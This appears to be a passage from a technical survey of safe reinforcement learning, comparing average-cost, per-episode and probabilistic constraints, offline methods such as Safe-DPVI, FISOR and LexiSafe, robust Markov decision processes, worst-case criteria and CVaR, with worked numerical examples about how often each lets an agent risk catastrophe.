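*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a constraint on every episode as a stricter notion of safety than a constraint on average cost. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes three versions of the stricter constraint, which limit the total cost, the states the agent may enter, and the cost of each step.

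*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example of how a limit on average damage differs from a limit on damage in every episode. Each move to the left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and a move to the right ends the episode. If no episode may have more than 5 units of damage, the best policy moves left five times and then right. If only the average must be at most 5, the paper's optimal policy moves left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies earn an average reward of 5, but the second exceeds 5 units of damage in about 33 percent of episodes and reaches 20 or more in 2.6 percent.

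A constraint on average cost also limits the tail to some extent. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality gives P(C ≥ b) ≤ l/b, so with an average cost of 5, at most half of all episodes can have a cost of 10 or more. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an expected-cost constraint with a suitable cost function can imply a probabilistic one, but that the two are not equivalent.

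When the cost counts unsafe time, it is easy to overlook the difference between limiting the average cost and limiting the probability of any unsafe step. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces a limit on the probability of leaving a safe region with a limit on the average share of time outside it, which is easier to optimize. The new condition is necessary for safety but not sufficient. If every 100-step episode contains one unsafe step, the agent is safe 99 percent of the time, but no episode is safe throughout. A designer can still bound the probability of any unsafe step by tightening the limit, since that probability is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. To guarantee a probability of at most δ in 100-step episodes, the designer has to limit the average share of unsafe time to δ/100.

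### When average cost is the catastrophe rate

If an episode costs 1 when it contains a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, its expected cost equals the catastrophe rate. A limit on expected cost is then also a limit on the catastrophe rate per episode, so the constraints on average cost and on probability are equivalent. If the limit is zero, both are also equivalent to the constraint on every episode.

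This holds only if the designer charges the cost once per episode and doesn't discount it. With γ = 0.99, a catastrophe at step 500 counts as 0.0066, so a limit of 0.001 on discounted cost would allow such a catastrophe in 15 percent of episodes. The rate is also an average over starting states. A hospital could meet a limit of one in a thousand with a policy that harms one in a hundred of the frailest tenth of its patients and nobody else.

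When costs are graded, the expected cost no longer equals the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a scratch costs 1, a crash costs 100 and the limit on average cost per trip is 1. A car that scratches its paint on every trip meets the limit, and so does a car that never gets a scratch but crashes once in 100 trips. The agent can therefore crash more often and stay within the limit by avoiding scratches. The constraint still keeps the crash rate at or below 1 in 100 trips, and a higher cost for crashes would lower that bound. A separate constraint for crashes, with a cost of 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, is simpler.

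### A lower bound on reward and an upper bound on cost

An offline learner has to estimate cost as well as reward from data. It searches for high reward among the policies that appear to meet the cost limit, so it tends to find policies whose cost it has underestimated. A pessimistic learner therefore uses an upper bound on cost along with the usual lower bound on reward.

Amani and Yang (2021), in *Doubly Pessimistic Algorithms for Strictly Safe Off-Policy Optimization*, use both bounds in an algorithm called Safe-DPVI. Like PEVI, it works backwards from the last step. At each step it does the following:

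1. Estimate the cost of every action and add a penalty large enough that the sum is probably no lower than the true cost.
2. Keep the action probabilities for which the average of this upper bound is at most τ, and also those of one policy already known to be safe.
3. Estimate the Bellman backup of every action and subtract a penalty, as in PEVI.
4. From the action probabilities it kept, choose those with the highest average lower bound on return.

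With probability at least 1 − 2δ over datasets, the resulting policy has an expected cost of at most τ at every step, in every state. Its suboptimality relative to the best safe policy is bounded by a sum of penalties, as in PEVI, but PEVI's factor of 2 becomes

α = 2 + 2H/(τ − τ₀)

where τ₀ is the highest expected cost of the known policy in any state at that step. The larger factor arises because the data may not show that the best safe policy is safe. The proof then mixes that policy with the known one until the mixture qualifies, and the less slack the known policy has, the less of the best policy the mixture can contain.

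Amani and Yang describe their bound as nearly matching PEVI's, and it does in how it shrinks with more data. But in their experiment, with H = 100 and τ = 0.01, α is at least 20,002 even if the known policy has zero cost.

The limit also applies to each step. The experiment uses a simulated pendulum, and the cost of an action is the probability that the pendulum moves to an unsafe angle. With a policy at the full limit of 0.01, the pendulum would move to an unsafe angle at least once in about 63 percent of 100-step episodes. Reducing that to one in a thousand episodes would require a τ of 0.00001, and therefore an α of at least 20 million. The measured "success rate" was the share of time steps in safe states, so it doesn't show how many episodes were free of violations.

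Safe-DPVI also needs a known policy that is safe in every state, which rules out states where failure is already inevitable.

### FISOR: separating recoverable states from the rest

Zheng and colleagues' method, FISOR, allows for such states. It aims for a hard constraint, meaning no violation at any step. A function h(s) is positive in unsafe states and negative in safe ones, and the value of a state is the worst h on the best available path:

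V(s) = min over π of max over t of h(sₜ)

A state is feasible if V(s) ≤ 0, which means that some policy can avoid every violation from there. FISOR learns this value from recorded transitions with the update

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ · max{ h(s), V(s′) }

and approximates V(s′) by the lowest Q among the actions that the data contain in s′. It then learns a policy by weighted imitation. In feasible states, recorded actions with higher reward get more weight, and those with Q above zero get none. In infeasible states, the actions that best reduce future violations get the most weight. When the policy runs, it draws 16 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest Q.

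An expected total cost would be harder to use for this purpose. It is zero in every feasible state, but a neural network's estimate is almost never exactly zero, so many feasible states would look infeasible. When Zheng and colleagues used expected total cost instead, the reward on one driving task fell from 0.73 to −0.33.

They prove that a policy that starts in a feasible state and only takes actions with Q ≤ 0 never violates the constraint. The proof uses exact values, and the definition of V fits a world without chance. In a random one, training fits Q to an average over next states. The experiments set h to −1 in safe states and 25 in unsafe ones. If an action leads to permanent failure with probability p and to lasting safety otherwise, the update gives

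Q = −1 + 26γp

which stays below zero until p reaches about 4 percent. The risky action in the two-action problem would have a Q of about −0.97 and count as feasible. FISOR's final choice among candidates could still favour the safe action, at −1, if the estimates were precise enough. A successor called FOCAL, which Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, uses the same two values of h but takes the candidate with the highest estimated reward among those with Q ≤ 0. With accurate estimates, it would take the risk.

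Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 tasks from DSRL, a benchmark of recorded simulations with a cost for unsafe steps. They counted a policy as safe if its average cost per episode was at most 10 on some tasks and 5 on the others. FISOR was the only one of the seven methods they compared that met the limit on all 26 tasks. But its average cost was zero, to two decimals, on only 7 tasks, and on one car-pushing task it was about 8.9 per episode. Without the training for infeasible states, which teaches the policy to recover, the cost on one car task rose from 0.26 to 4.61 times the limit.

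Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that this protocol tests average cost, not safety in every state. They also report how FISOR's results vary over three training runs. On one walking task, its cost averages 0.97 of the limit with a standard deviation of 0.59, so at least one run must have exceeded the limit. The same is true of FOCAL on a car task, where the mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 1.10.

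### LexiSafe: safety first, then reward

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks the two goals in lexicographic order, so the second matters only when options are equal on the first. Each training step updates the same policy network in two phases. The first phase imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those with lower future cost. The second gives more weight to those with a higher value of future reward minus λ times future cost, and adjusts λ with the Lagrangian rule.

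To adjust λ, the learner needs the cost of its current policy. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating this from a random batch of the data, but that gives the cost of the policy that collected the data. If that policy exceeded the cost limit, λ can keep rising even after the learned policy has become safe.

Their safety theorem bounds the expected cost of the policy from the first phase by the limit κ plus a term proportional to

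c_m · √(C_safe · (d L log d + log(1/ϱ))) / ( (1 − γ)² √N )

Here c_m is the highest cost of a single step, C_safe measures coverage, d and L are the numbers of parameters and layers in the network, N is the number of records, and ϱ is the probability that the bound fails. With γ = 0.995, as in the experiments, and a million records, 1/((1 − γ)²√N) is 40. For a network with thousands of parameters, the whole term would far exceed 200, the highest possible discounted cost when c_m = 1, unless the unstated constant is tiny. Yang and colleagues concede that bounds of this type may be loose. A second theorem bounds the final policy's shortfall in reward. Neither theorem bounds the final policy's cost, which the second phase could raise.

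LexiSafe kept average cost within the limit on all 12 tasks in its main comparison, with 250 test episodes per task. The table shows six of these tasks, with costs scaled so that the limit is 1.

| Task | FISOR reward | FISOR cost | LexiSafe reward | LexiSafe cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwimmerVel | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| HopperVel | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| HalfCheetahVel | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
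| CarRun | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| BallCircle | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| DroneCircle | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

LexiSafe earned more reward and had more violations on all six. This follows from its definition of safety, which gives priority to meeting the cost limit rather than minimizing cost. Few people would describe this as putting safety first if the cost represented deaths, because once the average is within the limit, the second phase can let cost rise up to the limit to earn more reward.

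A version that handles several costs is closer to the separate crash constraint suggested above. In a driving simulator, it reduced crashes first, then speeding, and then increased reward while keeping both costs within their limits. For comparison, Yang and colleagues subtracted weighted costs from the reward, but none of the crash weights they tried, up to 5,000, gave a satisfactory policy.

### When no policy qualifies

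A method that uses a true upper bound on cost can rule out every action when the limit is strict. The dataset discussed earlier has 500 records of each action and no failures. An action that fails 0.6 percent of the time would produce such a record about 5 percent of the time, so the 95 percent upper bound on each action's failure rate is about 0.6 percent. A limit of 0.1 percent per decision would therefore rule out both actions.

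This mistake is at least safer than the LCB rule's, which led the learner to take the risky action because the two penalties cancelled. Here they don't cancel, because the learner compares each bound with a fixed number. But the safe action also fails the test. To pass, it would need about 3,000 records without a failure, or 3 million if the limit were one in a million.

The bounds for sequences of decisions are much looser. Ma and colleagues add an uncertainty penalty to the cost and prove that if a policy keeps this inflated cost within the limit, its real cost is also within the limit, with high probability. With 50 states, 15 actions, a discount factor γ of 0.99, 95 percent confidence and 1,000 records of every action in every state, their formula adds about 26 to the cost of each step, even if the real cost of a step is never more than 1. They acknowledge that the problem with the inflated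 cost "might admit no solutions".

FISOR and LexiSafe avoid this difficulty because they don't add a penalty guaranteed to cover the error in their cost estimates. However, they can mistake unsafe actions for safe ones. If the data contain no violations, h = −1 throughout the data, and FISOR has no basis for classifying any action as unsafe. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* uses a written safety rule to handle this case.

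One response to infeasibility is to relax the requirement. Ma and colleagues replace their formula with a smaller penalty, which they raise after each episode if the real cost was above the limit and lower if it was below. This worked in their gridworld, but it gives up the guarantee, and an offline learner has no new episodes to adjust from. In theoretical work, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) loosens the limit slightly when small violations are acceptable and tightens it when they are not. Even a small change can matter for catastrophes, because adding 0.001 to a limit of one in a million makes it about a thousand times looser.

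Another response is to fall back on a known policy. Safe-DPVI always keeps one among its options, so it never runs out of candidates. *DOPE* (2021), an online method, uses a safe baseline policy for the first episodes, until it has enough data for its own constrained problem to have a solution. The learner's bounds can't supply the evidence that the known policy is safe, so it must come from another source, such as engineering knowledge or a much longer record. If surgeons cause a catastrophe in one operation in a thousand, their practice can't serve as the fallback for a limit of one in ten thousand. A designer could instead accept the surgeons' level of safety. *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* aims to outperform a reference policy while keeping the same level of safety, which here would mean the same rate of catastrophe.

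The agent can also refuse to act, or hand the decision to a mentor. Refusal is safe only if doing nothing is safe. A warehouse robot can usually stop where it is, but a car that stops in the fast lane may cause a crash, and a septic patient may die if nobody chooses a treatment. In such cases, the catastrophe rate of refusal must be estimated like that of any other action.

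## Worst-case return in robust Markov decision processes

A cost constraint applies to the real environment, which an offline learner knows only through estimates. A robust Markov decision process makes doubt about those estimates part of the problem. The designer supplies an uncertainty set, which contains every model of the environment that might be true, and the agent looks for the policy with the best expected return under the worst of them:

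max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here 𝒫 is the uncertainty set, and E_P is the average over episodes if P is the true model. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) developed the standard theory. Iyengar describes the problem as a game in which the agent picks a policy, and an adversary who sees the policy then picks the model that gives it the lowest expected return.

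The adversary chooses the probability of each outcome but not which one occurs, and the objective is the average return over those outcomes. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore describes the robust objective as averse to epistemic uncertainty and neutral towards aleatoric uncertainty. Rigter considers this objective natural for a policy that runs many times, because good and bad runs average out, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a catastrophe.

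The usual robust objective counts a rare but costly event in proportion to its cost and its worst-case probability, so it nearly ignores the event only if the product of the two is small. Ni and Lai (2024) therefore overstate slightly when they write, in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, that this objective ignores such events.

The set can represent two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from scarce data and shrinks as data accumulate. *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a set of this kind to turn ordinary offline learning into a robust problem. The other arises because the environment may differ from the one that produced the data. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that meets different friction or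 terrain after training. More data from the old terrain don't reduce this uncertainty, so the designer has to choose the size of the set.

### The robust backup

Both founding papers solve the problem by working backwards, as PEVI does. This requires an assumption called rectangularity, which means that the adversary's choice of probabilities for one state and action doesn't restrict its choice for any other. The value of a state is then

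V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

where the sum is over next states s′, and 𝒫(s, a) contains the plausible probabilities for action a in state s. The "Bellmin" backup of Thomas and colleagues takes the worst next state that is possible. The robust backup takes the worst set of probabilities and then averages over next states, so an unlikely disaster has only a small weight.

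Without rectangularity, the robust problem can be NP-hard, as *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes. But assuming rectangularity can make the worst case worse than any real possibility. Suppose a drone flies out and back in a steady wind from either the west or the east. A west wind makes the outward flight fail 2 percent of the time and doesn't affect the return flight, and an east wind does the reverse. In either wind, 2 percent of trips fail. A rectangular set also allows a west wind on the way out and an east wind on the way back, which raises the worst case to almost 4 percent.

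A rectangular adversary can also change the probabilities each time the agent returns to the same state. Iyengar points out that this is the wrong model when the true probabilities are fixed but unknown. He proves that a policy that always acts the same way in the same state has the same worst-case value in both cases. An agent that adapts to what it observes could do better against fixed probabilities, but the robust backup doesn't search for such a policy.

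Iyengar tested the method on randomly generated problems in which the agent decides when to stop a process and collect a reward. Each set was meant to contain the true probabilities with 95 percent confidence. Under the estimated model, the robust policy's expected return was about 15 percent lower than the ordinary policy's, but its worst-case expected return was more than 2.5 times as high. Both returns are averages over episodes. The two policies differed in only a few states.

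### Why the robust policy can still take the risk

The set often contains every distribution within some distance ρ, called the radius, of the estimated one. Total variation distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With this distance, the worst case moves ρ of probability from the best outcomes to the worst one.

In the two-action problem with failure valued at 0, suppose the radius for the risky action is 0.01. Its worst-case failure probability is then 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011, and its worst-case expected return is 0.989. If the designer knows that the safe action always returns 0.8, the robust policy takes the risky action. It switches to the safe action only if the radius exceeds 0.199, which makes the worst-case failure probability more than 0.2, or 200 times the true rate.

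Many robust methods use the same radius for every action. The adversary can then make the safe action fail too, with probability ρ.

| Radius | Risky action, worst case | Safe action if it cannot fail | Safe action with the same radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.989 | 0.8 | 0.792 |
| 0.1 | 0.899 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.799 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

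With a shared radius, the robust policy takes the risky action until ρ exceeds 0.995, because the adversary lowers the safe action's return almost as much as the risky action's. LCB's penalties similarly cancelled when both actions had 500 records.

A penalty for failure changes the choice more easily, but robustness adds little to this effect when both actions have the same radius. A radius of 0.01 for the risky action alone lowers the penalty threshold from 199 to about 17.2. If both actions have that radius, the threshold is 197, because the adversary adds 0.01 to both failure probabilities and their difference is still 0.001. So robustness favours the safe action here mainly if the designer already knows that the safe action is less likely to fail than the data alone can show, and builds that knowledge into the uncertainty set.

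### Sets that exclude a failure nobody has seen

When the model is uncertain because data are scarce, the designer can choose a set of models that probably contains the true one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), for example, uses past observations to construct a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability. If a catastrophe is missing from the data, the region's shape matters as much as its size.

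Iyengar's main choice uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

KL(P ‖ P̂) = Σ P(s′) · log( P(s′) / P̂(s′) )

The uncertainty set contains every distribution P whose divergence from P̂, the estimate from the data, is at most t. If P gives any probability to an outcome that P̂ puts at zero, the ratio of P to P̂ for that outcome is infinite, and so is the divergence, which puts P outside the set however large t is. Iyengar's worst-case solution multiplies each estimated probability by a positive factor, so it also leaves such outcomes at zero.

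For 95 percent confidence with two possible outcomes and n records, his formula sets t to about 3.84/(2n). If 500 records of the risky action include no failure, t is 0.0038, but the set contains only the model in which failure is impossible. About 61 percent of datasets of this size contain no failure, so the stated 95 percent confidence is wrong here. It relies on a large-sample approximation.

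Other sets include models in which the unobserved failure can happen. Nilim and El Ghaoui's shorter paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, also uses the divergence in the other direction, KL(P̂ ‖ P). The resulting set includes every model under which the observed data are reasonably likely. A small failure rate p makes 500 records without a failure only a little less likely, so the set includes small positive values of p. The paper also allows prior information, which can act like extra records. For example, a designer could add one imaginary failure before estimating P̂, so that the estimated failure rate is above zero. Iyengar's third family of sets replaces the KL set with a larger one based on total variation.

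| Set built from 500 records without a failure | Worst-case failure probability |
|---|---|
| KL(P ‖ P̂) | 0 |
| KL(P̂ ‖ P), same t | 0.38 percent |
| KL(P ‖ P̂) after adding one imaginary failure | 0.7 percent |
| Total variation, derived from the same t | about 4 percent |

If failure is worth −1000, each of the last three sets gives the risky action a negative worst-case return, so an agent that knows the safe action can't fail will choose it. If the agent instead has 500 uneventful records of the safe action and treats them in the same way, the safe action has the same worst-case failure probability as the risky one but a lower reward for success, so the robust policy takes the risky action under all four sets.

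*Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024) criticizes distance-based sets in general because they don't let the designer control precisely which alternative models count as plausible. A finite list of models gives the designer that control. For example, the designer could list one model in which the risky action fails once in a thousand times and another in which it fails three times in ten, with the safe action never failing in either. The risky action's worst-case expected return is then 0.7, and the robust policy avoids it even with failure valued at 0. According to Nilim and El Ghaoui, a list of K models takes about K times as much computation as a single model.

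Training several models on the same data also produces a set of possible models, but the designer doesn't choose what they predict. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) takes the worst case over a set of learned models. If the data contains no failures, nothing in it requires any of those models to predict one.

### Must the failures be in the data?

Cohen and Hutter object more broadly to using robust methods to avoid catastrophes. They write that this research assumes the transition probabilities are approximately known everywhere. An agent can only learn these probabilities by exploring everywhere, including every failure state that the robust policy is supposed to avoid. They add that an advanced agent may face a changing environment and kinds of failure that nobody has seen before, which a model with a fixed, finite list of states doesn't represent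 well.

The objection is right for the set defined by KL(P ‖ P̂), which can include a failure only if it appears in the data, but it is less convincing against uncertainty sets in general. Iyengar's t depends on the number of records for each action, so the set is larger where data are scarcer. For an action with no records, a designer can allow every possible distribution, and the robust policy will then avoid that action much as LCB does.

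Panaganti and colleagues' method shows how a robust learner can allow for failures without seeing any. It uses a total-variation set, and it rewrites the worst-case value of the next state as

max over η of { η − E[ (η − V)₊ ] − ρ(η − Vₘᵢₙ) }

Here V is the value of the next state, E is the average over the environment that produced the data, (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and η is a number that the learner adjusts but keeps at or above Vₘᵢₙ, the lowest value of any state. For the risky action with failure at 0, the best η is 1, and the formula gives 1 − 0.001 − 0.01 = 0.989, as before. If the data contain no failure, the formula gives 1 − 0 − 0.01 = 0.99, because the last term still subtracts 0.01 for a failure missing from the data. The learner needs no data from other environments.

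The formula requires Vₘᵢₙ, which is hard to find when there are too many states to list. Panaganti and colleagues therefore assume a known fail-state with zero reward. The learner then doesn't need to observe that state, but someone has to specify it in advance. The assumption also fixes the value of failure at 0, the value for which the robust policy took the risk above. A designer can still make failure much worse than the other outcomes by rescaling the rewards, as before, so that those outcomes are all worth close to 1.

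Their guarantee also assumes that the data cover every policy, including reckless ones. If some policy would often drive off a bridge in the environment that produced the data, the dataset must include enough records of the states during the fall. Cohen and Hutter's objection applies directly to this assumption.

Later methods weaken the data coverage requirement. *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (2023) requires good coverage of only the optimal policy. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents a method that is cautious about both scarce data and a changed environment, and that also works with partial coverage. Offline robust learning therefore does not always require records of reckless driving.

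The problem of unseen states is harder to remove. A total-variation adversary can send the agent to a state that never occurs in the original environment, so even unlimited data from that environment wouldn't show what happens next. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) calls this support shift and avoids it by assuming that the lowest worst-case return from any starting state is zero. This holds, for example, if there are fail-states with zero reward that the agent can't leave. Again, the designer supplies the value of the catastrophe because it can't be learned from the data.

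*Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2024) addresses a different part of the objection by letting the next observation depend on the whole history. Its uncertainty sets still surround a single model of the environment that produced the data. If a new kind of harm isn't among the outcomes in that model, changing their radius won't add it. Newer methods therefore address the objection about exploration fairly well, but not the one about unforeseen failures. Cohen and Hutter's agent considers a much wider class of possible worlds, but they describe the computation it requires as intractable in general.

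### What sample-complexity results bound

Theorists usually evaluate a robust learner by its robust suboptimality, which is the best achievable worst-case expected return minus the worst-case expected return of the learned policy. Sample complexity is then the number of records needed to bring robust suboptimality, rather than ordinary suboptimality, below ε.

*Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that the number of samples needed does not have to grow exponentially with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), as earlier work had suggested. For large problems described by d features, *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Shi and Chi, 2024) proves a bound for total-variation sets under minimal assumptions about coverage. The bound improves on earlier results by a factor of at least d, apart from logarithmic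 terms, so a problem with 100 features could need a hundredth of the data.

These results bound a difference between averages, so a limit on the catastrophe rate again depends on the cost C of a catastrophe. Suppose the learned policy's robust suboptimality is at most e, and let W be the comparator's worst-case expected return. In every model P in the set, the learned policy's task reward T_P minus its expected cost of catastrophes is then at least W − e, so its catastrophe rate satisfies

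p_P ≤ (e + T_P − W) / C

Unlike an ordinary suboptimality bound, this limit covers every model in the set at once. If the comparator avoids catastrophe in all of those models, W doesn't depend on C, and a larger C tightens the limit as long as e grows more slowly than C. But if a total-variation set lets every action fail with probability ρ, the comparator fails too, and W contains the term −ρC. The limit for a single decision then can't fall below ρ, even if the policy is perfectly safe in the real environment.

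### Planning for the worst outcome

Planning for the worst outcome means not averaging over the possible outcomes within each model. García and Fernández distinguish this criterion from the worst case over models in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Heger proposed it in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (1994) because expected value can be a dangerously misleading guide to decisions, and introduced a learning rule for it called Q̂-learning.

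In Heger's example, which García and Fernández reproduce, one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but can return as little as 44 + 2γ. Another always returns 310 + 2γ. Heger's criterion selects the second policy, whose expected return is 1 lower but whose worst-case return is 266 higher.

In the two-action problem, the worst outcome of the risky action is 0 and the worst outcome of the safe action is 0.8. An agent that follows Heger's criterion and knows both facts always plays safe, even with failure valued at 0 and even if the risky action fails once in a billion times. It needs neither a penalty nor a radius. Learning those facts from experience is another matter, because Q̂-learning updates an action's value to

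min{ Q̂(s, a), r + γ · max Q̂(s′, a′) }

The estimate can fall but never rise. If it starts above 1, then after 500 uneventful records of the risky action it has fallen only to 1, so the learner still prefers that action. A single recorded failure lowers it to 0 permanently, regardless of later successes. The learner therefore avoids the action only after a failure has been recorded.

The criterion also stops being useful once every action can fail. If the safe action fails once in a billion times, both actions have a worst outcome of 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer either. Because the criterion ignores how likely failure is, it rates a careful driver and a reckless one equally if both could crash. This flaw is more serious than the one García and Fernández describe. They repeat the common complaint that the criterion is too restrictive because it considers severe events that may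 be so rare they never happen, but considering such events is the purpose of the method when they are catastrophes.

García and Fernández report that Gaskett (2003) tested Q̂-learning in a simulated world with a cliff and random movements. The agent failed to reach its goal, and Gaskett found that the algorithm's extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. If a random slip could cause a fall on every route, the worst outcome of each route would be a fall, and the reward at the goal would not affect the agent's choice.

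Gaskett proposed a compromise, β-pessimistic Q-learning, which estimates the value of an action as

r + γ · [ (1 − β) · max Q(s′, a′) + β · min Q(s′, a′) ]

At β = 0, the rule is ordinary Q-learning. At β = 0.5, the agent was about as pessimistic as with Q̂-learning, but it sometimes reached the goal. The rule discourages the agent from walking along the edge of a cliff, where one wrong step is fatal, because it assumes that the agent will sometimes take the worst action in the future. The two-action problem has no later action, so β has no effect, and with failure valued at 0 the agent takes the risk.

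## Optimizing the worst outcomes instead of the average

Heger's criterion judges an action by its single worst outcome, and expected return averages over all of them. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the two. It is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, so with α = 0.1 it is the average return in the worst tenth of episodes. At α = 1 it equals the expected return, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst possible return. For a return Z, the formula is

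CVaR_α(Z) = max over w of { w − E[ (w − Z)₊ ] / α }

where (x)₊ is the positive part of x, as before. The best w is the return that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. For costs, the worst outcomes are the highest ones, so the signs change and the maximum becomes a minimum.

In the two-action problem with failure valued at 0, the worst 10 percent of the risky action's outcomes consists of all its failures (0.1 percent of outcomes) and enough successes to make up the other 9.9 percent. The best w is 1, and the formula gives 1 − 0.001/0.1 = 0.99. The safe action's CVaR is 0.8, so an agent that maximizes CVaR at α = 0.1 still chooses the risky action. It switches to the safe action only when α is below 0.005.

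| α | Risky action | Safe action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.005 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.001 or less | 0 | 0.8 |

A failure with probability p lowers the risky action's CVaR by p/α, so a catastrophe much rarer than α barely affects CVaR unless the designer gives it a large cost. For a one-in-a-million failure to count without a large cost, α would have to be below 0.000005. At that level, it would take two million episodes to collect ten from the tail.

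A designer can also set α too low. If an action's probability of failure is at least α, its CVaR is 0, no matter how far the probability exceeds α. If the safe action also fails, with probability 0.0005, the agent prefers the safe action only when α is between 0.0005 and 0.003. Below that range both actions score 0, as they do under Heger's criterion.

### An adversary with a limited budget

CVaR has an equivalent definition that resembles the robust problems of the previous section. An adversary reweights the outcomes to make the average as low as possible, but may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α:

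CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of E[ ξZ ], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ ξ ] = 1

With α = 0.1, the adversary can raise the risky action's failure probability from 0.001 to 0.01, which again gives 0.99. Because it multiplies probabilities, it also widens the gap between a more dangerous action and a less dangerous one, unlike the total-variation adversary. If the safe action fails half as often as the risky one, the penalty needed to deter the agent from the risky action falls from about 399 to about 39.

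However, this adversary, like one restricted to Iyengar's KL set, can't add a failure that has zero probability in the estimated model. So if the learner estimates the risky action's failure probability as zero, the action's CVaR is 1 at every α.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) extend the adversary to sequences of decisions in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*. The adversary can change the transition probabilities at every step, but the product of the factors by which it changes them along any trajectory must not exceed 1/α. The paper proves that the worst-case expected cost under this limit equals the CVaR of the total discounted cost. With α = 0.1, the limit is 10, so an adversary that makes one bad transition five times as likely can make a later one on the same trajectory at most twice as likely, unless it makes other transitions on that trajectory less likely.

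An agent that minimizes the CVaR of cost is therefore also robust to model errors of a certain size, and Chow and colleagues present this as a reason to use CVaR for both purposes. But the size of those errors depends only on α, so the agent gets the same protection whether it has ten records or ten million.

### Risk per episode and risk per step

This result concerns static risk, which applies CVaR once, to the return of the whole episode. Dynamic risk applies CVaR at every step, to the value of the next state, so the adversary's budget resets at each step. Chow and colleagues credit Osogami with showing that dynamic risk is equivalent to a robust Markov decision process with a rectangular uncertainty set. They call this approach very conservative, because the worst can happen at each step.

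Whether dynamic risk is more conservative depends on the kind of harm. The table compares the measures on two problems with 100 steps each. In the first, every reward has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the table shows how much each measure deducts from the expected return. In the second, each step has a 0.001 probability of causing a catastrophe that ends the episode, and the table shows the probability of catastrophe that each measure assigns.

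| Measure | Deduction for noise | Assumed probability of catastrophe per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 9.5 percent |
| Static, α = 0.1 | 17.5 | 95 percent |
| Dynamic, α = 0.9 at each step | 19.5 | 10.5 percent |
| Dynamic, α = 0.1 at each step | 175 | 63 percent |

Under dynamic CVaR with α = 0.9 at each step, the agent is slightly more cautious about ordinary noise than under static CVaR at 0.1, but it treats the catastrophe as only slightly more likely than it is, with a chance of one in 900 at each step instead of one in 1,000. Static CVaR gives the catastrophe much more weight because it averages the worst tenth of whole episodes, and nearly a tenth of all episodes contain a catastrophe.

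Rigter and colleagues describe static risk as time-inconsistent. An action that looks less risky at one moment may not later, so the best policy depends on what has already happened in the episode. Chow and colleagues handle this by adding the current risk level to the state. The level starts at α, and after each transition their algorithm multiplies it by the adversary's factor for that transition.

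This can make an agent less careful after bad luck. Suppose α is 0.001, low enough to rule out the risky action, and an early setback puts the episode among the worst thousandth. The adversary's factor for the setback is 1,000, so the risk level rises to 1. From then on the agent maximizes the average return and takes the risky action. In a hospital, such an agent would take risks with the patients who are already doing worst.

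### One penalty for ignorance and chance

Rigter and colleagues use dynamic risk in an offline method called 1R2R, in which a single calculation makes a policy averse to both uncertainty from scarce data (epistemic) and uncertainty from chance (aleatoric). The method trains several neural networks to predict the next state. Disagreement between the networks represents epistemic uncertainty, and the spread that each network predicts represents aleatoric uncertainty.

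To simulate a step, 1R2R draws ten possible next states from the networks and continues from one of them, chosen at random but weighted toward states of low value. With α = 0.5, for example, it chooses among the worst five. The policy then trains on an equal mix of simulated and real steps.

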